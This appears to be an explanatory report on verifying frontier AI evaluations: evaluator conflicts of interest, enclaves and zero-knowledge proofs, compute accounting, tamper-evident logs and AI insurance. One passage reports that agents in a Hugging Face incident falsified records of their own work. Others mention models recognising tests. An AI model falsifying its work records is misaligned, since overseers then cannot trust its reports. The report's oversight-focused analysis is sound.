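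Commercial evaluators are growing as well. Vals AI tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, which is closer to what the bank wants to know than METR's work is. Vals AI began the year with eight staff and now has about 30. In August it announced that it was raising $40 million, CNBC reported.

METR's policy also bars donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR therefore has no fee to lose, as an audit firm would, but it disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer could end both without breaking any promise to pay. Developers also control the timetable. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

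Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, arguing that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors to build tools for monitoring AI agents. It refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, but it is looking first for customers at the frontier of building or using agents, which could include developers it evaluates. An evaluator that hopes to sell software to a company it evaluates has a conflict of interest similar to Andersen's. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved a board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. That director can resist pressure from investors, but can't replace the revenue Apollo would lose if a customer left.

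In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It is now assessing OpenAI, so the larger share came from people with a financial interest in a competitor. Such donations could make an evaluator too lenient on the donors' employer or too harsh on its competitors. No evidence suggests that they have affected Transluce's findings, and readers can consider the possibility only because Transluce published the figures.

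### The critics

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Joe Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the AEF-1 standard. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies and evaluators had similar connections.

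These connections don't show that anyone changed a finding, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. But Bak-Coleman's main point is about whether the public can reasonably trust the arrangement. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy sets a similar test: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds gaps in AEF-1. The standard covers whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. One person on METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "no" about simultaneous employment. (Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures.) The standard also bars a developer from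 controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts of the Gujarat reform depended on each other. Rechecks give auditors little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still wins them clients, and assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the audit. The remedies proposed for AI are also partial.

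A pooled levy would break the link between an auditor's conclusion and its next fee. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. In 2025 they estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company, which would cover at least one high-assurance audit a year at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. But developers could stop contributing to a voluntary fund if they disliked the assessors' findings, so the levy would have to be compulsory to give auditors much security. Even a compulsory levy wouldn't stop a developer from restricting auditors' access. Anthropic says it favours pooled or government funding in the long term but is paying for Faculty's work itself because the work is urgent.

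Philanthropy lets an evaluator refuse all money from developers, but makes it dependent on donors. Bak-Coleman worries about donors with stakes in AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. Funding can also be concentrated. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, lists in *Funders* a single grant of $22.7 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Donors who care mainly about catastrophes are also unlikely to pay for checks on one bank's filters.

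Public money can pay for routine checks that donors ignore. METR already receives some from Britain's AI Security Institute and through a contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own interests. A minister who wants the country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome a damaging report, and can cut the auditor's budget.

Random assignment stops developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. It works best when there are many qualified auditors, but few can examine a frontier developer. A public body could start by choosing at random from a short list of qualified firms and giving each a fixed term. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period. Rotation reduces the profit from pleasing one client, but Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors' terms shows that it isn't enough while developers still choose the next auditor.

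### Rules for people and for audit firms

A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from judging a company they have just left, or taking a job there soon after judging it. Employees who leave a developer may also hold shares they can't yet sell, so the rules need to cover investments too. These restrictions would leave fewer experts eligible. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Barring evaluators from assessing a former employer's models for a year or two seems a reasonable compromise, because they could still assess other developers.

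Disclosure is much less restrictive and keeps those experts available. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, as Bak-Coleman notes, and AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also proposes that evaluators signal potential conflicts in their results. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, however, and the bank cannot calculate how much less to trust a report because its lead author recently worked for the developer. When a conflict is serious, the evaluator should step aside.

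Accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms that a firm is competent, would help the bank identify a capable auditor. California has passed a law creating a register of AI auditors. Accreditation by itself does little to change auditors' incentives, since the auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat were certified.

A body that inspects auditors goes further, because it makes a false report more likely to be exposed. After Enron, the United States created a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it, and companies continued to pay for their own audits. An inspector of AI auditors would need staff who can tell a weak test from a strong one, and evaluators and developers would compete to hire the same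 people.

Researchers who test a public model without the developer's permission can lose their accounts or face legal threats for breaking the terms of use. Legal protection for good-faith research would help them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a proposed system for reporting flaws in AI models, based on the one used in software security, where researchers usually warn the company privately and give it time to fix the problem before publishing. Uninvited researchers don't need a developer's goodwill to get their next contract, but they see only what ordinary customers see and are often unpaid. Invited auditors need protection too, and Koivula and Tlaie propose a safe channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

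## Can evidence be checked without revealing secrets?

The developer still decides what an auditor can see, whoever pays for the audit. An evaluator that wants to keep its test questions secret would ideally run the model on its own computers, but that requires a copy of the weights, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Evaluators usually send the questions to the developer's service instead, so the developer can read them and, by accident or on purpose, train its next model on them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a copy of frontier weights just to keep a test secret. The bank can't watch the test and has to trust what both sides say about it.

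Cryptography and secure hardware can replace part of this trust.

### Committing to a secret

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which works like a fingerprint. Changing one weight in a model changes the string completely. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights has therefore committed itself to one exact model without revealing it. An evaluator can do the same with its questions. (If the test is short, the evaluator adds a long random number before hashing, because outsiders could otherwise hash likely questions until one matched.)

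A hash can't show that anybody ran the test. To show that, the two sides need a secure enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. The chip can then sign an attestation, a record of exactly what software it has loaded.

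### A test inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a protocol for testing a model this way. With the hashes published in advance, a test would go as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run the test. Each publishes the hash of its own secret, the weights or the questions.
2. The enclave starts, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and signs an attestation covering its software and its public key.
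3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash of the software against the version it expects. Each also supplies a random number for the attestation to include, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes both, runs the test and calculates a score.
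6. The enclave signs a statement tying the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the software. This goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.

The third step is of little use unless people can connect the software's hash to code they have read. Otherwise, an outsider learns that some fixed program ran, but not which one. Trask and colleagues therefore want anyone who compiles the published code to get an identical file, and so the same hash.

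Each side may also have code it wants to hide. Trask and colleagues let each side black out such code, provided the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

At the end, the bank can conclude that a model with this hash, run by this software on questions with this hash, got this score. It doesn't have to take the developer's or the evaluator's word for it, but it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that the manufacturer and the cloud company aren't working together to deceive it.

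The bank can't tell from a signed score whether the questions were any good, because an enclave will also sign the score from a useless test. The model can also still recognise that it is being tested, because the enclave hides the questions only from the developer's staff. The developer may also run several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which a frontier developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. All 27 results could have had valid signatures, so a signature doesn't rule out this kind of selection.

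### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot, which they believe was the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for evaluation across two organisations. Researchers have since used larger models and real secrets.

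| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits, 2025 | Google pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model from 2019 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed; weights public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite; weights secret |
| Test | Five rows of a public biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Private prompts |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 | Ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud | One Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud |

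In 2024 the participants needed 28 minutes to prepare, approve and run the test, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving code. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still thought legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive because it didn't use graphics chips. With the enclave, they paid $5.80 for 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip. Their introduction gives a lower ratio, 21.7, but that matches their figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

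The Google pilot was the first in which two organisations used an enclave to protect real secrets from each other, according to the participants. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI tested Gemini on prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results of its test. This keeps the prompts secret for use on the next model, but Google can't check the grading for mistakes unless AVERI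 shows it the responses.

Trask and colleagues admit several gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, but it agreed to go ahead. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the bank would have to trust Google as the model's owner, the cloud provider and the checker of the attestation. The arrangement probably protects well against accidental leaks, but it is much weaker evidence for anyone who suspects Google of cheating. Running the next test in another company's cloud would help.

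The paper reports no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini. MLCommons says that even a high score on its benchmark means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe.

### What enclaves cost, and how they fail

Enclaves on graphics chips need not slow a model down much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with up to 397 billion parameters on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with and without the protection. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed. Standard software lost 30% to 40%, mostly because of problems an engineer could fix. Longer answers reduced the loss. In one series of runs it fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to 1% for answers of 2,048, so it would probably be at the high end for a multiple-choice test,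 where answers are short. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. Their results also don't extend to models that need several machines, where the protection blocks some of the fastest ways of moving data.

The security sometimes fails. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, interfere with the enclave as it runs, or give the processor false information about where data is in memory. If a chip's secret numbers leak, a thief can sign false attestations. When researchers publish a new attack, relying parties can refuse attestations from the affected versions, but they can't know about unpublished attacks.

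A cautious evaluator could repeat the test on chips from several manufacturers. Suppose attackers have an independent 5% chance of having broken each of three brands. The chance that they have broken all three, and so could fake every result, is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But the weights are now in three places, and the chance that at least one brand leaks them is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Schnabl and colleagues point out this trade-off, which gives the bank more reliable evidence but puts the developer's weights at greater risk.

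### Is the bank getting the tested model?

A provider can save money by testing a large model and quietly serving a smaller one, as Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT*. A provider can also deploy the wrong version by mistake.

Attestation can detect both. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the model that serves customers also runs in an enclave, which won't start unless the hash of the weights matches the one in the audit. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score, which the customer's software can check. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system that confirms it has reached a genuine H100 in its protected mode while setting up a private conversation.

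The bank should ask what the attestation covers. If the cyberattack filter runs on another computer, the developer could turn the filter off without changing the hash of anything in the enclave. The attestation would have to cover the filter and its settings too.

Without attestation, the bank can compare the model's answers with those of the tested version. Schnabl and colleagues' results show how hard this can be. They ran a compressed Llama model in three set-ups and the uncompressed one in a fourth:

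| | Compressed, three set-ups | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to general-knowledge questions | 51.4%, 52.6%, 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4%, 2.0%, 1.7% | 2.6% |

On 500 questions, the scores of two identical models would differ by more than about six percentage points only one time in twenty. The 7.5-point gap between the first and last set-ups is therefore just large enough to raise suspicion, though part of it may come from the compressed model's shorter context (the amount of text it can consider at once). The toxicity scores would not help, because the bank would need roughly 100,000 prompts for each model to reliably tell a rate of 2.4% from one of 2.6%.

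Comparing the wording of answers uses more of the evidence than comparing scores. The bank sends the same prompts many times to its own service and to a trusted copy, and checks whether particular words appear equally often. The same weights can give different answers on different hardware, so the bank has to allow for harmless differences. A provider that recognised the test prompts could send only those to the real model, so the prompts should look like the bank's normal work and arrive at unpredictable times.

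An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can check the model's internal values. A method called TOPLOC records a compact fingerprint of these values as the model answers, and the evaluator repeats the calculation to see whether its own values are close enough to those recorded. This suits open-weight models, but most evaluators have no copy of a closed model's weights.

### Proving an answer mathematically

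A developer can also attach a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. The bank's computer can check the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

This is practical only because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that grids A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiply to give C. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. Instead, a checker can pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and see whether

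A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

To check a claim that multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives C, a checker can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, this takes about three million multiplications. If C is right, the two sides always match. If the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number near two billion, as a clock wraps round at twelve, a wrong C passes at most about one time in two billion. Proof systems apply more elaborate checks to every step of the model. The developer must commit to its intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, or it could invent results to fit them. In a zero-knowledge proof, random masking disguises the values that the checker sees.

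In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described such proofs as infeasible for large models. The proofs have since come to require much less computation. The first row below comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Solberg built one of the systems and describes Anthropic's FlashProve as a competitor.

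| System | Model size | Proving time on one graphics chip | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 140 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 19 MB | Yes |

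The rows aren't directly comparable because FlashProve, by default, checks only the one token that follows a passage, while Sable checks a whole reply, including where it stops.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the answer, so no provider would prove every reply. The bank could instead ask for proofs of a random sample after the provider has committed to its answers. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 5% of the answers, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, the 60 proofs would cost about $4.

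Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models, because about 20,000 proofs of this kind would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but can serve at most 688,127 batches from one commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes that limit by applying a new mask to the weights in each proof, but it needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model the size of FlashProve's.

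Both Sable and FlashProve must replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour slightly. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The developer must therefore serve the whole-number version, and evaluators must test it, or the proof will be about a slightly different model from the one the bank uses. As with attestation, the proof doesn't cover filters outside the model.

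*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a faster protocol in which the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check takes about 12. But the check would miss a change that doesn't affect the chosen path, so each check would give the bank less certainty.

### Logs that show tampering

Some of the most useful evidence is a record of what a company did months ago. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an entry from June changes its hash and every later one. A developer that sends the latest hash to several outsiders every day can't alter the June entry without their noticing. The outsiders learn nothing about the log's contents from the hashes. They should also compare the hashes they received, in case the developer keeps different logs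 for different people.

With such a log, OpenAI could have shown Australian investigators in October that nobody had edited its record of the Medicare break-in since June. The bank could have an auditor check every change to its filter, including one that lasted only a weekend. A log can also expose selective publication if the test software records every score before anyone sees it, because a developer that tries 27 versions would leave 27 entries.

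But a log preserves false entries as well as true ones. In the Hugging Face incident, agents falsified some of the records of their own work, and hashing those records afterwards would only have preserved the forgeries. Software that the agents can't reach has to write the entries as events happen, and somebody has to check that software. When the security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing personal data in protected hardware, it judged its own coverage reasonable overall but noted limits on how much of the attestation and the log it had examined.

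### Accounting for computing power

An auditor looking for a secret training run can start with the developer's chips, since large runs need many chips for a long time. Brundage and colleagues say the private information auditors should see includes how the developer allocates its computing power. An AAL-3 audit would depend on this information.

The basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 66 million hours of declared training, research and customer service, and 4 million hours when chips were idle or under repair. That leaves 2 million hours, less than 3% of the total, unexplained. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing hours amount to

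2 million × 3,600 × 400 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. In this example, which uses invented figures for the developer, the missing hours would be enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on nearly 5 trillion tokens. If the compute accounts balance only to within 3%, an auditor could therefore rule out a very large hidden run, but not one of this size. An auditor should state the smallest run it could have detected.

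A developer could also hide a training run by recording it as computing done for customers. The auditor can compare the recorded hours with customers' bills and look at the traffic between chips, which is usually much heavier in training. Tamper-evident meters would make the figures harder to change later.

Cryptographic proofs can test whether a declared training run matched the developer's description. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, it takes 131 seconds to prove the calculations for a 512-token sample. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) can show that developers followed a declared data policy when making smaller adjustments after the main training. Its proofs take about 17 seconds per training step in the least demanding set-up. At these speeds, an auditor could check only a tiny sample of a frontier run.

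Proof of one run can't rule out others. The developer might have rented chips through a subsidiary or trained a model in another country, and if nobody connected those machines to the meters, its reported computing would still match the meter readings. To find those machines, an auditor would need chip sales records, electricity bills and cloud invoices from sources other than the developer.

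## What do business customers and insurers accept as evidence?

When a bank buys a frontier model today, its procurement staff will probably ask for the same documents they request from any software supplier, then read the system card and negotiate a contract. The bank is unlikely to receive a signed score from a secure enclave or a report by an embedded evaluator. Its insurer may later ask what the bank did to check the model.

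### What the bank receives

| Document | Who examines what | How long it holds | What it says about the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The developer's own staff write the answers | Until something changes; buyers often repeat it yearly | Only what the developer asserts |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accounting firm tests security controls over a period, typically three to twelve months | It covers only that past period; buyers usually want a new one each year | Almost nothing |
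| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body checks how the company manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | Three years, with yearly check-ups | That the company has a process for assessing its AI, not how the model performed |
| System card | The developer tests a named model, sometimes with outside evaluators | Until the model, its filters or its tools change | More than the others, but the developer chooses what to report |
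| Contract | Lawyers agree the terms; nobody examines the model | The length of the contract | What the developer promises, and what it will pay if the promise fails |

Questionnaires are cheap, and a false answer may help the bank in a later lawsuit. But a true answer can still mislead. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, point out that a company could tick "yes" for encryption even if it encrypts its data badly, or "yes" for multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts.

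SOC 2 is a reporting scheme from the professional body for American accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The accountant might take a sample of software changes and check that somebody approved each one. This could help the bank, because switching off the cyberattack filter is a software change. But the developer decides which systems the report covers and may leave out the filter or the research computers that hold unreleased models. The bank should read the description of the system and the list of failed controls, which matter more than which accountant signed the report.

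ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so companies with very different test results can hold the same certificate. Suppose two developers each run 1,000 attacks on their filters, record the results and ask a manager to decide whether the risk is acceptable. One filter stops 990 attacks and the other stops 600, but the second developer's manager accepts the risk because competitors do no better. Both developers can be certified. The certificate does make it more likely that someone ran the tests and that someone senior saw the results, but a customer would have to ask for those results to find out how well the filter works.

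Developers' standard contracts guarantee the bank little. OpenAI limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Other developers have comparable terms. If the bank pays $7 million a year and a failure costs it $100 million, it bears at least $93 million itself. Developers commonly promise to cover customers against intellectual property claims, but that promise doesn't extend to cyberattacks, fraud or regulators' fines, which are probably bigger worries for a bank.

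CSIS reports that even very large customers accept these terms because only a handful of companies sell frontier models. The bank may do better by using the contract to get evidence. It could ask for the exact model version in writing, notice before anyone changes a filter, permission to run its own attacks, and a deadline for reporting incidents.

### AIUC-1

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a certificate for AI agents in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says the company presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The certificate has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls address dangers that existing certificates don't cover, such as prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads) and unauthorised actions.

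Under AIUC-1, outside auditors check the company's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether they can make it misbehave. This testing is the main advance over ISO/IEC 42001. According to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, the standard is updated every quarter as new threats appear.

But the certificate covers the agent, which may be a small company's product built on another company's model. If the bank buys a certified customer-service agent that runs on Claude, the certificate doesn't cover Claude itself. If Anthropic replaces the underlying model, the agent could run on the new one for up to three months before it is tested again, which is a long time.

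AIUC also sells insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a liability policy of up to $50 million that is tied to an AIUC-1 audit. The company's named policyholders include ElevenLabs, an early customer that makes AI voices.

AIUC therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that AI agents need certificates and insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million to build the "insurance, audit, and certification infrastructure" for agents, and that its investors included a co-founder of Anthropic. One AIUC co-founder sits on METR's board and another used to work at Anthropic, as they disclosed in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

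Combining certification with insurance could make the certificate more trustworthy, because an insurer has to pay claims when a certified product fails, while an ordinary certifier loses little. But AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for other insurers, which carry the risk. Those insurers have the strongest reason to ask whether the standard is strict enough, and AIUC will lose their backing if it is too lax. In the meantime, AIUC has the usual incentive to be lenient with paying customers.

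### Pricing a $100 million loss

An insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay in an average year. It then charges more than that, to cover its costs, its profit and the money it must hold in reserve. The share of premiums that goes on claims is the loss ratio. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. (Trout works for AIUC, though he says it didn't fund the paper.) With a target of 50%:

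premium = yearly probability × loss ÷ 0.5

Suppose a developer wants insurance against a $100 million loss, perhaps from a lawsuit after its model helps with a cyberattack. The insurer thinks the probability of that loss in a given year is between 0.1% and 5%. Expected claims are then between $100,000 and $5 million a year, and a premium set at twice the expected claims would be between $200,000 and $10 million.

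The insurer has to choose from a range of prices in which the highest is fifty times the lowest. It will probably choose one near the top, partly because a developer that knows its own risk is low won't pay a middling price (adverse selection). Insurers told Trout that they might cover catastrophic AI risks for about 6% to 10% of the policy limit, or $6 million to $10 million for this policy. At a 50% loss ratio, that price corresponds to a risk with a yearly probability of 3% to 5%.

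An audit can narrow the range:

| What the insurer believes | Yearly probability | Premium if it prices at the top of the range | Premium if it prices at the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an audit | 0.1% to 5% | $10 million | $5.1 million |
| After a good audit | 0.5% to 1% | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| After a bad audit | 4% to 5% | $10 million | $9 million |

A good audit result saves the developer between $3.6 million and $8 million a year in premiums, which would easily pay for an AAL-2 audit at the low end of its estimated cost. A bad result brings no saving, and it raises the premium by $3.9 million if the insurer had been charging a mid-range price. A developer that expects a bad result will avoid the audit unless the insurer requires one for coverage.

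These percentages are more precise than anything an auditor could provide, because nobody can observe a yearly probability of 1%. An auditor can find that the filters withstood six weeks of attack and that the weights are well protected, but the insurer then has to guess how far those findings should lower its estimate.

### Few losses and fast change

Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, so they don't have to guess in this way. Frontier AI has very few comparable policies. By the 3/*n* rule for clean trials, 60 years of cover without a claim would rule out a yearly claim probability above 5%, and 3,000 years would rule out one above 0.1%. Five developers with one policy each would take 12 years to accumulate 60 years of cover and 600 years to accumulate 3,000. Those totals would support the estimates only if the developers' risks stayed the same throughout, but developers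 replace their models several times a year.

Losses from AI so far vary enormously. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of the nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable, including information asymmetry. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market that year and found that most answers were based on opinion, because insurers collected little data on how their clients used AI.

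The most dangerous models can be the hardest for insurers to price. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos for safety reasons, so most underwriters (the people who assess risks for an insurer) can't study it. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and public benchmarks that are no longer useful leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An audit report would help, but underwriters would need to see more than the public version.

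### One fault, a hundred claims

Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks for $100 million each. Auditors have examined every bank, and the insurer is confident that each has a 1% chance of a loss this year. It charges each bank $2 million, or $200 million in total.

| | Each loss has a separate cause | All the banks use one model, and one fault causes every loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
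| Chance of claims above $500 million in a year | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Claims in the 1-in-100 bad year | Roughly $400 million | $10 billion |

Average claims are the same in both columns, but $10 billion is fifty years of premiums. The insurer would have to find investors willing to risk that sum. If they wanted a return of 8% a year, the insurer would have to pay them $800 million a year, and premiums leave only $100 million a year after average claims.

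Better audits make a shared fault less likely but don't reduce the loss it would cause. If auditing the developer as well cut the annual chance of such a fault from 1% to 0.2%, the insurer would expect the loss once in 500 years instead of once in 100, but it would still be $10 billion. Auditing only the banks might not reduce the chance, because the fault is in the model. To reduce the loss, the insurer has to lower its coverage limits, sell fewer policies or choose banks that use different models. The last option is hard when a few developers supply nearly everyone.

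Insurers worry more about many related claims than about any one large claim. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Leung and colleagues examined 26 AI policies, older types of policy and exclusions, and found none that covered losses correlated across policyholders. Private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear accidents and terrorism alone, so governments supported or organised that cover.

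### What insurers exclude

Most companies' existing insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The law firm Jones Day, in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), argues that many traditional policies should still pay. For example, insurance for employment disputes may cover a claim that a chatbot discriminated in hiring.

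Insurers are now deciding whether to exclude AI from their liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and offences such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. An insurer could try to use that wording to refuse a claim in which somebody merely alleges that AI was involved, though courts usually read ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour.

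CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and in April The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. These numbers overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically and has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. But Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

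Two surveys of insurance for AI risks give very different figures, and much of the difference comes from what they counted. A Geneva Association table of 14 AI risks and eight main types of corporate insurance marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. Leung and colleagues looked at combinations of 55 threats and 26 products and exclusions. Of the combinations on which the market had taken any visible position, they classed 53% as covered and 20% as excluded. They included new specialist policies, and treated a risk as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They warn that a count based on policy wording would find much less cover. The bank should therefore ask its insurer for the policy wording, and ask in writing whether it covers a loss caused by an AI agent.

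### What insurers sell

| Seller | What the policy covers | Reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
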